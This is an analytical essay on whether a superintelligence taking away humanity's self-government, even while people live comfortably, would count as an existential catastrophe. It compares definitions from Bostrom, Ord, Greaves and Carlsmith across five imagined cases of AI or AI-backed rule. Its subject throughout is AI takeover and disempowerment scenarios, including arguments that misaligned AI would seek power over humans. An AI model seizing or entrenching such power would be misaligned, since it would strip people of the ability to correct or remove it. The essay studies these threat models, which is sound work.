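# Superintelligence, Human Self-Government and the Definition of Existential Risk

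## The question and five test cases

A superintelligence would be an AI system, or a group of systems, that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Much of the writing on the dangers of such systems concerns human extinction, but some concerns an outcome in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, and lose the ability to govern themselves. Some philosophers and AI researchers class this outcome with extinction as an existential catastrophe. Others regard it as a different kind of harm, a political one, though possibly very large. They disagree partly about what would happen and partly about what the word "existential" should cover.

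In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, talked to a journalist about computers that might one day run a country's economy or its nuclear defences. *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in *Life* magazine (Darrach, 1970), reports him as saying that once such computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive at the machines' sufferance. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he added. Minsky was badly wrong to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but his remark does not depend on that timetable. Just before quoting it, Darrach distinguishes between a computer that might destroy "man's social order" and one that might destroy man. Keeping humans as pets fits the first, milder outcome, since pets are alive and may be very well looked after but decide nothing important.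 If humans go on living but no longer rule themselves, has an existential catastrophe happened?

### The basic terms

Here, self-government means people's collective ability to decide how to run their society, change those decisions, and replace whoever carries them out. People can delegate decisions and still have this ability. For example, a parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates still governs, as long as it can change the bank's mandate or dismiss its governors.

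*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related idea, control, which it defines as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control comes in degrees, and one group can have it while another has lost it. This helps answer an objection the paper reports, that humanity never had control and so has none to lose. Humanity has no common government, and a great many people today live under rulers they cannot dismiss, so the control that AI systems could take away is partial and uneven, but it could still be lost entirely. The paper also argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because enough disruption would leave nobody governing.

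Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 100 units and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 10. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64. An event could cut the chance of the better future to 10 per cent without killing anyone, and the expected value would fall to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. The hard part is deciding what the units measure. If living under one's own government is part of what makes a future good, losing it lowers the 100 itself. If self-government matters only for what it brings about, such as peace or health, losing it lowers the value only if the new rulers do worse at securing those things.

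As a working definition, an existential risk is a risk of an event that destroys humanity's future or most of its value. Extinction plainly qualifies. Recent writing on AI often includes loss of power as well. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) counts "durable disempowerment of humanity" among existential risks, along with threats to humanity's existence and a collapse too severe for recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), has a similar list of three endpoints and adds that permanent disempowerment could happen while people remain alive and materially prosperous. Such lists record how people use the term, but they do not show that the usage is right. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that including disempowerment requires a judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

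### Three ways of losing power

"Disempowerment" is a loose word. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales separates three forms of it: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He mostly leaves open how bad each would be.

Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Roughly, one party has power over another when it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. Such power can be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the team's good. By contrast, an AI system would dominate people if it controlled the armed forces and could make people work for it, with nothing obliging it to consider their interests. On the account Bales takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, having this ability is enough for domination, even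 if the system never uses it.

Incapacitation is damage to people's ability to get food and shelter, form friendships, find something worth doing and otherwise build good lives for themselves. If AI systems acquired nearly all the land, energy and raw materials, people might be unable to live decently even if no one gave them orders and the systems had no goals concerning them.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. For example, AI systems might choose which technologies to develop and which laws to adopt, and human opinion would make no difference.

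Bales describes a future in which people keep control of most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-scale civilisation. The people on Earth are well fed and manage their own affairs, but they have no say in nearly everything the AI civilisation does. Bales allows that some readers will refuse to call this disempowerment, and he thinks that choice of word is hard to separate from whether the situation is undesirable. He adds that if the AI systems had moral status and outnumbered humans, their greater influence might be just once they existed, but it would not follow that people should want to create them.

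A less remote case comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay rich or grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. The paper compares the relative form to the present-day situation of the Indigenous cultures of North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever, with modern tools and wider distribution, but remain marginal within the states that surround them.

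How much a loss of power matters must also depend on who held the power before. Bales remarks in a footnote that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from the loss of democratic control. The dictator's subjects never governed, and they may be better off once he loses power. Yet Bales's definition of disenfranchisement covers both cases, since it requires only that no human process shapes civilisation, whether that process is democratic consultation or one man's whims. Disenfranchisement is therefore not quite the same as the loss of self-government, because under a human tyrant humanity still has influence over civilisation in Bales's sense, even though almost nobody alive has any.

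### Five test cases

Five imagined arrangements help to show where the main views part company.

*Hostile AI rule.* AI systems govern without regard for human interests. Humans survive in poor conditions, much as in the absolute disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe. They cannot remove the systems.

*Benevolent AI rule.* An AI system makes the decisions and makes them well. People are healthy, prosperous and mostly content, and nobody can remove the system if that changes. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises a version from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers much the same prospect to be slavery under a kind owner.

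*Nominal self-government.* Elections and parliaments continue, but AI systems in effect make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The state they describe may have less crime and better public services than before, and life in it could be good. Voters can reverse everything on paper, but it is unclear whether they could in practice.

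*AI-backed dictatorship.* A few humans rule everyone else through AI systems, which do the work that once required the cooperation of soldiers and officials. How people live depends on the rulers, and only they could end the arrangement.

In *revocable delegation*, humans hand most decisions to AI systems but keep a working power to take them back. Day to day, this might look the same as benevolent AI rule, with the same prosperity and the same systems making the same choices. Sienicki and Sienicki exclude it from their existential endpoints. They argue that people routinely delegate decisions, and that the existential concern begins only when people permanently lose the means to revise what they delegated.

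The word "working" matters because a society may keep a right of revocation that it cannot use without severe harm. When Darrach asked why people could not unplug a computer that got out of hand, Minsky replied that switching off a system that runs a whole economy is like cutting off the country's food supply, and that a rival power would take advantage of the gap. A right that is this harmful to use is closer to nominal self-government than to revocable delegation. Those two cases will probably be the hardest to tell apart in practice, because a society can move from one to the other without any change to its constitution.

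The table applies Bales's three forms to the five cases. Some entries are open to dispute. In particular, whether benevolent AI rule counts as domination depends on whether power over people is illegitimate even when its holder uses it for their benefit.

| Test case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benevolent AI rule | Disputed | No | Yes |
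| Nominal self-government | Probably, if the AI systems could resist being overruled | Not necessarily | Yes, in effect |
| AI-backed dictatorship | Yes, by other people | Depends on the rulers | No, in Bales's sense |
| Revocable delegation | No | No | No, while the power to revoke still works |

Hostile AI rule is the easy case, since it is bad on almost any account of what makes a future good. Benevolent AI rule is harder to classify. It involves the loss of self-government without the suffering, so anyone who calls it an existential catastrophe must hold that this loss is enough by itself. AI-backed dictatorship is hard for a different reason. Humans remain in charge of civilisation, so a definition based only on humanity's influence as a species would not capture what has gone wrong.

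### Badness, severity and likelihood

People arguing about these cases often confuse three separate questions: whether the loss would be bad, whether it would be bad enough and lasting enough to be existential, and whether it is likely. A country that loses its independence and regains it after fifty years has suffered a bad loss, but hardly anyone would call it existential. An existential outcome can also be very unlikely but may still deserve attention because so much is at stake.

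Sparrow, for instance, argues about how bad superintelligent AI would be. He holds that it would be disastrous for human freedom even if it were friendly. He assumes for the sake of argument that such AI may arrive, and admits that he struggles to form an opinion on how likely that is. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, is mainly concerned with how likely disempowerment is. Dung argues that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of goals that an AI system might wrongly acquire, so a system with such goals would try it, and if it were capable of succeeding by 2100, humanity would be disempowered by then. Dung says that this conclusion has immense moral significance, but how immense must depend on whether the people of 2100 are dead, destitute or comfortable.

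Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe for more than one reason. In some passages, they say that people without influence might end up unable to feed themselves, so that disempowerment leads to extinction or something like it. Elsewhere, they say that humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential even if the quality of life never fell below today's level. This second claim is the contested one, and it needs its own argument, because a reader can accept that mass starvation would be an existential catastrophe and still doubt that losing influence while staying prosperous would be.

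Sienicki and Sienicki are more careful on this point. They use one quantity, running from 0 to 1, for how much effective influence people have in a given state of the world, and another for the probability that humanity avoids losing that influence permanently. A low value of either does not establish that a permanent loss has occurred. People might, for example, have almost no influence for a century and then recover it. To establish a permanent loss, someone would have to explain why no realistic way back remains, and such a claim about the future is difficult to support.

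The question that Minsky's remark raises has three main answers. The first is that losing self-government is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of the future's expected value, which benevolent AI rule might not do. The second is that permanently losing self-government is an existential catastrophe in itself, however well people live afterwards. The third is that the loss would be a grave political harm, worth great effort to prevent, but not an existential catastrophe.

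## How existential catastrophe has been defined

Whether benevolent AI rule would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what the term means, and people use it differently. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, report that most scholars of the subject count human extinction as an existential catastrophe but few count only extinction, and they found just one author who did. Broader definitions include the collapse of global civilisation, a permanent curtailment of humanity's potential, or suffering on an astronomical scale.

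### Bostrom's grids

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the concept by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. He divides them into six categories, with a scope that is personal, local or global and an intensity that is endurable or terminal. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. A terminal outcome either annihilates the people it affects or cripples them irreversibly, greatly reducing their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. Besides death, Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

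The prisoner in the example may be healthy and well fed for fifty years, but his sentence is still terminal in Bostrom's sense because he cannot live the life he would choose. If everyone were permanently in that position, it would seem to belong in the same category as extinction. Sparrow, who considers benevolent AI rule a kind of slavery, could appeal to this reasoning.

In two of Bostrom's own examples of oppressive world regimes, however, the loss consists of good things that never happen. In one, a religious or ecological movement dominates the world, uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and permanently stops humanity from developing to what he calls a posthuman level. He compares this to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a stable world government that achieves only a very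 small part of the possible good. This is close to AI-backed dictatorship, and Bostrom says that whether it qualifies as an existential catastrophe depends on the group's values. A government that nobody could remove, but that achieved most of the possible good, would apparently not qualify.

Whether a catastrophe counts as existential also depends on how long it lasts. A Nazi-style Reich that ruled for ten years would be "endurable" on the global scale, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

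In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) added two categories to the grid: risks that affect many generations and risks that affect all or almost all future ones. He also renamed the worst degree of severity from "terminal" to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. This change matters for benevolent AI rule. People under such rule might never live the life they aspire to, which would make it terminal by the 2002 wording, but it is hard to call it crushing if their quality of life stays high.

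The 2013 definition itself still refers to potential. A risk is existential if it threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or else the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development. Bostrom divides such risks into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, by which he means capabilities that give close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature:

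- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

A world regime that blocked new technology would count as stagnation. A society run by a superintelligence would more probably reach technological maturity, so the question would be whether its future was a flawed realisation. Such a future must be both "irremediably" flawed, meaning that nobody could feasibly correct the flaw later, and "dismally" flawed, meaning that it contains only a small part of the value it could have had. Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive classes, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination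 require a value judgement. We therefore could not tell from a complete description of who governs, and how, whether benevolent AI rule counts as an existential catastrophe.

He also advises people who are unsure of their values to treat an outcome as an existential risk if they reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if there would in fact be nothing bad about it. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they would risk choosing a future that was badly flawed in a way they had not noticed. On this advice, someone who thinks there is a modest chance that self-government is a large part of a good future has reason to treat benevolent AI rule as an existential *risk*, without deciding whether it would be an existential *catastrophe*.

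A global authority strong enough to monitor the whole population could prevent some catastrophes, but Bostrom warns in the same paper that without adequate safeguards it would also create serious existential risks, including flawed realisation under a totalitarian regime.

### The objection from genocide

*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's classes rank genocide too low. The 2002 grid lists genocide as local and terminal, so it cannot be existential. World wars, mass enslavement and the plague do not count as existential either, because humanity as a whole survived them. The chapter finds callousness in Bostrom's remark that from the perspective of humankind even the worst of these were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

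The objection concerns substance as well as tone. According to the chapter, people who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by eliminating some ways of being human and setting new rules for those who remain. That would be a lasting constraint on humanity's potential, so genocide ought to pass Bostrom's own test. The chapter also draws on the idea, from Hannah Arendt, the political theorist of totalitarianism, that some people can permanently lose all access to politics, and it equates losing one's political being with losing one's existential condition. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through many of the hardships others now dread from the climate crisis, such as ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration.

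The best reply is that the grid measures scope and intensity separately, so genocide has the same intensity as extinction and differs only in scope. Bostrom says that calling a global risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and that his ten-year Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. On this reading, "existential" means that everyone's future is at stake, and a word for that is useful. The chapter also overstates its case in claiming that an event could only count as existential once nobody was left to measure it, since stagnation and flawed realisation both leave people alive.

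This is a good defence of the definition, but a weaker one of how Bostrom uses it. He holds that, for any given probability, existential risks are more serious than all others, and he suggests that even the tiniest reduction in them might be worth more than saving a billion lives. If classifying a risk as existential gives it that much priority, excluding genocide has practical consequences. The reply also does not refute the argument from Arendt. If a people suffers an existential loss when it loses its political standing, humanity would suffer one if everyone lost theirs, whatever their standard of living. Bostrom's grid can accommodate this only if political standing is part of the potential it measures.

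### Ord's dystopias and risk factors

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition need not mention extinction separately, because extinction destroys that potential. Ord sorts catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world where civilisation has permanently collapsed, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value.

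If the loss of self-government belongs anywhere in this scheme, it belongs under dystopia. Hostile AI rule fits easily there, but benevolent AI rule fits only if a world of healthy, prosperous and mostly content people has little or no value because they do not govern it. That is a much stronger claim than saying they have lost something important.

A harm can also increase existential risk without being an existential catastrophe. Introducing an interview with Ord, Fitch describes risk factors as things that will not end humanity but could make people much more susceptible to threats that would. An AI-backed dictatorship that lasted thirty years and then fell would be a risk factor if its recklessness with weapons raised the chance of eventual extinction. If that chance rose from 10 to 15 per cent (invented figures), preventing the dictatorship would have reduced existential risk by five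 percentage points. So someone who doesn't value self-government for its own sake may still have a reason to protect it.

### Whose potential?

Ord writes "humanity" where Bostrom writes "Earth-originating intelligent life", but both terms can include more than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom says there is no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species tracks what people have reason to value, and he takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Ord, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only known beings that respond to moral reasons and argument, and that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents they give rise to. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers the two definitions essentially equivalent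 and reads "humanity" as short for Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient.

These definitions differ in how they apply to AI. A superintelligence would pass Bostrom's test of intelligence almost by definition, so if it killed every human being and survived, Earth-originating intelligent life would not have died out. Bostrom could still call the result a flawed realisation, since one of his examples is a future in which unconscious machines replace biological minds and nobody is left to enjoy the wealth. The system would pass Ord's test if it responded to moral reasons, and Greaves's if it were sentient. Greaves adds that even a takeover by non-sentient AI that left humans extinct need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives.

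If AI systems can be members of "humanity", a civilisation they run is, awkwardly, one in which humanity in the broad sense still governs itself. If human beings lost power, that would then be a shift within the group, and it would count as a catastrophe only if it made the future much worse. Sienicki and Sienicki use a narrower notion. They track the survival of *Homo sapiens* separately, and they concede that human extinction is existential only on the assumption that no successors preserve humanity's prospects.

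A post by Convergence Analysis raises another problem with Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life". If humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, and the phrase would include it even though it did not descend from humanity. The post therefore prefers humanity "or its descendants".

### Extinction and value actually lost

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, tests a series of candidate definitions against cases. She begins with the extinction of the human species. The heat death of the universe would eventually end humanity anyway, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe. Successors with the same morally important properties could also replace *Homo sapiens* without great loss, so a better definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

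Even this definition is too narrow for her purposes, though some writers prefer to reserve the term for extinction. Analysts are at least as concerned about outcomes that are similarly bad but leave people alive. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence forever, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people have bad lives.

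She next considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is what would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. This definition counts only the loss that actually occurs, so nobody can be sure at the time whether an event qualifies. If an AI-backed dictatorship looked permanent but collapsed after ten years, it would not have been an existential catastrophe, although there would have been a high *risk* of one.

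Greaves regards this as a reasonable definition with an odd consequence. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. This slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is later born, and a century later it leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Under the definition, helping the stranger is an existential catastrophe. Counting only the harm contained in an event itself would exclude this case, but it would also exclude the central cases of extinction and permanent takeover, because most of their harm is spread over the future that follows. One might instead require that the harm be reasonably predictable, which would bring the definition close to one based on probabilities.

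### Expected value and alpha

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already defined existential catastrophe this way eight years earlier, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They reached this definition by imagining a totalitarian regime that takes control of the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. It seems wrong to deny that it is, because the reasons for avoiding it are the same as for other existential catastrophes. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, and it seems odd to have called it an existential catastrophe. They think this difficulty arises because potential comes in degrees. By "value" they mean whatever people care about and want in the world, which can include self-government.

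Greaves makes the proposal exact. In plain notation, an event is an existential catastrophe if

V(now) − V(event) > α × [V(now) − V(extinction)]

V(now) is the expected value of the future given present evidence. V(event) is the expected value if the event happens, and V(extinction) is the expected value if humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct. The left side is the fall in expected value that the event causes, and the bracket on the right is the fall that extinction would cause. The first fall must exceed a fraction alpha (α) of the second. Greaves suggests 0.9 and says that 0.5 would also be reasonable. She sees the somewhat arbitrary choice of figure as an advantage because the concept is vague in the same way.

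She mostly discusses welfare, meaning how well individuals' lives go for them, but notes that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could also count in principle. The inequality specifies how much of the future's value an event must remove, but whoever applies it must decide what has value, including whether self-government does.

The definition assumes that extinction would be very bad. Someone who expects enough suffering might rate the future at −20 and extinction at 0. With alpha at 0.5, the right side is then 0.5 × (−20 − 0) = −10. An event that changes nothing causes a fall of 0, which is greater than −10, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that people who do not think premature extinction enormously bad need a different benchmark, and says many of them would still want to count a totalitarian takeover as one.

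A large enough risk factor also counts as a catastrophe under this definition. Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it does not, and that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. The expected value is then 90. An event that raises the chance of extinction to 15 per cent lowers the expected value to 85, a loss of about 6 per cent, and is a risk factor in the ordinary sense. An event that raises it to 60 per cent lowers the expected value to 40, a loss of about 56 per cent. At an alpha of 0.5, that event is an existential catastrophe, even though it has killed nobody and extinction may never follow.

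### The secret lock-in

One of Greaves's cases shows the difference between two possible meanings of V(event). A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes, but powerful AI technology has made the dictatorship permanent. Only the regime's inner core knows this, though the rest of humanity may later find out.

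If V(event) is the value people should expect after learning that the event has happened, by standard conditioning on new evidence, then the discovery can itself count as an existential catastrophe. This is counterintuitive, because the takeover seems to be the catastrophe and the discovery only bad news about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future is worth 100 if the regime falls and 5 if it does not, and that the resistance has good grounds to put its chance of success at 60 per cent. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 = 62 before the discovery and 5 after it. The loss of 57 is 92 per cent of the 62 that would have been lost through extinction, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe at either value of alpha.

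Greaves avoids this by asking what the event would cause, instead of what it would be evidence for, using an operation called counterfactual imaging. Discovering the lock-in does not cause it, so on this reading the chance of overthrow stays at 60 per cent, the expected value stays at 62 and there is no catastrophe. She does not claim the case is decisive. Someone could accept that the discovery is a catastrophe without drawing any bad practical conclusion, because there is plausibly no way to make this bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely.

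The case also rules out a simpler definition, that an existential catastrophe is whatever makes people's rational expectations collapse over time. If the secret never gets out, expectations never collapse, so this definition would not count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe.

Even with imaging, whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how one describes it. Suppose the future was worth 100 beforehand. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over", and people's evidence supports a 60 per cent chance of overthrow, the expected value falls only to 62, which is too small a loss to count at either alpha. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over and cannot be removed", the expected value falls to 5, and the event easily counts. Anyone who applies the definition to a loss of self-government would have to say whether permanence is part of the event.

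One way to avoid this is to use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did. Greaves considers chances based on ordinary descriptions of the world, like the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put between one in three and even. In this sense, the secret technology lowers the chance of recovery as soon as the regime has it, regardless of who knows, and people finding out about it doesn't lower the chance further. Greaves slightly prefers probabilities based on evidence, because it is unclear which level of description should determine the chances. But if a permanent takeover happened in 2010 and everyone knew it, the evidence in 2023 would already include it. Supposing that it happened would then change nothing, so it would seem not to have been a catastrophe. One answer is to judge the takeover by the evidence available before it occurred.

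### The narrow escape hatch

In Greaves's other case, which concerns the word "potential", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. She thinks this chance is too small to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future is worth 100 before the takeover, extinction is worth 0, life under the regime is worth 5, and a successful revolt would restore the full 100. With a 1 per cent chance of recovery, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The loss is 94.05 out of 100, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if alpha is 0.9. With a 30 per cent chance of recovery, the expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5 = 33.5. The loss is then 66.5,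 so the takeover counts at an alpha of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The takeover counts at 0.9 only if the chance of recovery is below about 5 per cent, and at 0.5 only if it is below about 47 per cent. If the chance is between those two figures, people who agree about everything else could disagree about whether the takeover counts because they chose different values of alpha.

"Potential" could also mean the value of the best future still possible, a reading that Greaves finds in one of Ord's notes. If the best possible future was worth 100 before the takeover, it is still worth 100 afterwards, because people might overthrow the regime. On this reading no potential has been lost, whether the chance of overthrow is 30 per cent or 1 per cent. Greaves points out that potential might never be lost in this sense, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in theory restore humanity.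 Counting only realistic possibilities would lead back to expected value, because "realistic" here depends on how probable something is.

Another reading takes potential to be the expected value of the future, assuming that humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves also rejects this reading. People worry about permanent dictatorships largely because they do not expect humanity to act as well as it can, and the assumption excludes those scenarios. She concludes that the best reading of "potential" is expected value, and that using "expected value" in the definition is less confusing.

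Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if the escape hatch later closes, humanity will have suffered two existential catastrophes, because it lost most of the expected value when the regime took over and most of the remainder when the hatch closed. Whether this is right depends on how bad life under the regime is and how likely escape was. In the 1 per cent case above, closing the hatch lowers the expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16 per cent. In the 30 per cent case, it lowers the value from 33.5 to 5, a loss of 85 per cent, which counts as an existential catastrophe at an alpha of 0.5. If life under the regime were worth nothing, closing even the 1 per cent hatch would remove all the remaining value.

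Greaves's preferred definition adds the condition that the loss be permanent. She adds it to exclude an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which things return to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but it would be over by 2200, whereas the cases that worry people in practice make the whole future worse. If "permanent" meant that recovery must be impossible, the definition would again exclude the dictatorship with an escape hatch. But Greaves explains the condition as meaning that expected welfare is lower across the whole future. The dictatorship meets that condition because people's prospects under it are poor at every later date, even if they are not hopeless.

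### Verdicts on the five cases

The table below applies these definitions to the five test cases. "Potential" is Bostrom's and Ord's wording and is left undefined, as in their work. The expected-value column uses Greaves's inequality, including her condition of permanence.

Where an entry reads "depends on values", two people could agree on every fact about the case and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. On the scale used above, permanent benevolent AI rule would count as one at an alpha of 0.5 only if the future under it were worth less than 50, and at an alpha of 0.9 only if it were worth less than 10. A person who values only health, comfort and happiness might put that future at 90 or higher. To count it as a catastrophe at an alpha of 0.9, a person would have to believe that being governed by something nobody can remove takes away more than nine tenths of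 the value of an otherwise good future.

Whether hostile AI rule is an existential catastrophe also depends on values, though less obviously. Such rule is bad for humans on any plausible view, but if the AI systems are sentient and have good lives, those lives must also be counted under definitions that use the broad sense of "humanity".

| Test case | Premature extinction | Potential destroyed (Bostrom, Ord) | Value actually lost | Expected value lost (Greaves) | Best future still possible |
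|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI rule | No | Yes, if permanent; depends on values if the AI systems' own lives count | Yes, if it in fact lasts; same dependence on values | Yes, if recovery is unlikely; same dependence on values | No, while any way back is possible |
| Benevolent AI rule | No | Depends on values | Depends on values | Depends on values and on alpha | No, while any way back is possible |
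| Nominal self-government | No | Depends on values, and on whether voters could really take power back | Depends on values, and on whether they ever do | Depends on values, on alpha and on the chance that they will | No, while any way back is possible |
| AI-backed dictatorship | No | Yes, if permanent and most of what was valuable is lost; depends on values if the rulers govern well | Yes, if it in fact lasts and is grim; otherwise depends on values | Yes, if it is grim and recovery is unlikely; otherwise depends on values and on alpha | No, while any way back is possible |
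| Revocable delegation | No | No, while the power to revoke works | No, unless it in fact leads to a great loss | No, unless it makes such a loss very likely | No |

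## The view that it depends on how good the future would be

On one view, self-government matters mainly for what it helps secure, such as safety, prosperity and the chance to correct mistakes. Losing it is then an existential catastrophe only if most of the future's value is also lost. Hostile AI rule would probably cause such a loss, but benevolent AI rule might not, and could even be an improvement. People who hold this view can grant that self-government has some worth of its own, as long as they think it is a small part of the future's total value.

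### Carlsmith's sixth premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the case for worrying about AI takeover into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. If the first five are true, AI systems will have permanently disempowered nearly all humans by 2070. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith gives a probability of 95 per cent, the highest of the six, though he says he has not thought about it very much.

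Multiplying the first five figures gives a 5.4 per cent chance of disempowerment, and including the sixth lowers this to 5.1 per cent. (In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.) So in his calculation, disempowerment and existential catastrophe are almost equally likely. A reader who accepted his other figures but put the sixth premise at 50 per cent would get a 2.7 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, half the chance of disempowerment.

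Following Ord, Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths human civilisation could realistically take. He invites readers to substitute their own definition. He also recognises that making his definition more precise raises problems about possibility and probability, much the same ones that Greaves later examined.

Carlsmith spends more time on possible doubts about the premise than on arguing for it. Disempowerment would be much less bad if the AI systems went on to create a good future. This might happen if highly intelligent systems all converged on the same goals, perhaps because those goals are objectively right. Carlsmith finds this unconvincing, since a system built to lose at chess would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, just because it became more intelligent. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent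 agents would converge on cooperation because it would benefit them. But intelligent humans have committed many atrocities, and AI systems far more powerful than humans might gain little by being nice to them. He also allows that the systems might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or might partly share human values, and he leaves open how likely this is.

Carlsmith restricts the premise to *unintentional* disempowerment. He does not assume that humans should always keep power or have a deep right to it. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right course, but that people should choose it deliberately, knowing what they are doing. His 95 per cent therefore applies to systems that people have lost control of, in a world where such systems have already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, and not to an AI ruler that people deliberately installed.

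If only outcomes matter, whether people chose their ruler doesn't in itself make the future better or worse, but the way a ruler came to power is evidence about what it will do. A system that seized power probably has aims its makers would have rejected, whereas people who hand over power on purpose can at least try to pick a system with good aims. Carlsmith also wants humanity to have time to understand its options before it loses control. Neither a deliberate choice nor more time guarantees a good result, since people can choose badly, and a small group might install an AI ruler without asking anyone else.

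### From lost influence to lost value

Carlsmith does not spell out why disempowerment would destroy so much value. A fuller argument might go like this:

1. Human influence is what now keeps the future responsive to human interests.
2. If AI systems that were indifferent to those interests took power, they would remove this safeguard.
3. Without the safeguard, most of the future's value would probably be lost.

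Rulers have always needed other people to work, pay taxes and fight for them, which has given many of their subjects some influence over them. But this influence has protected people unevenly. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), points out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid hierarchy. Tens of billions of farm animals, which have no influence, live in misery every year. And even if human influence is what protects people now, a benevolent AI ruler's own concern for people would protect them in its place, though nothing would do so under a hostile one.

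The premise about indifferent systems fits hostile AI rule by definition, but it does not fit benevolent AI rule. A benevolent ruler that nobody can remove still poses a risk, because people could not step in if its aims changed or if it had misunderstood something important from the start. How much this risk lowers expected value depends on how likely such a failure is and how bad it would be.

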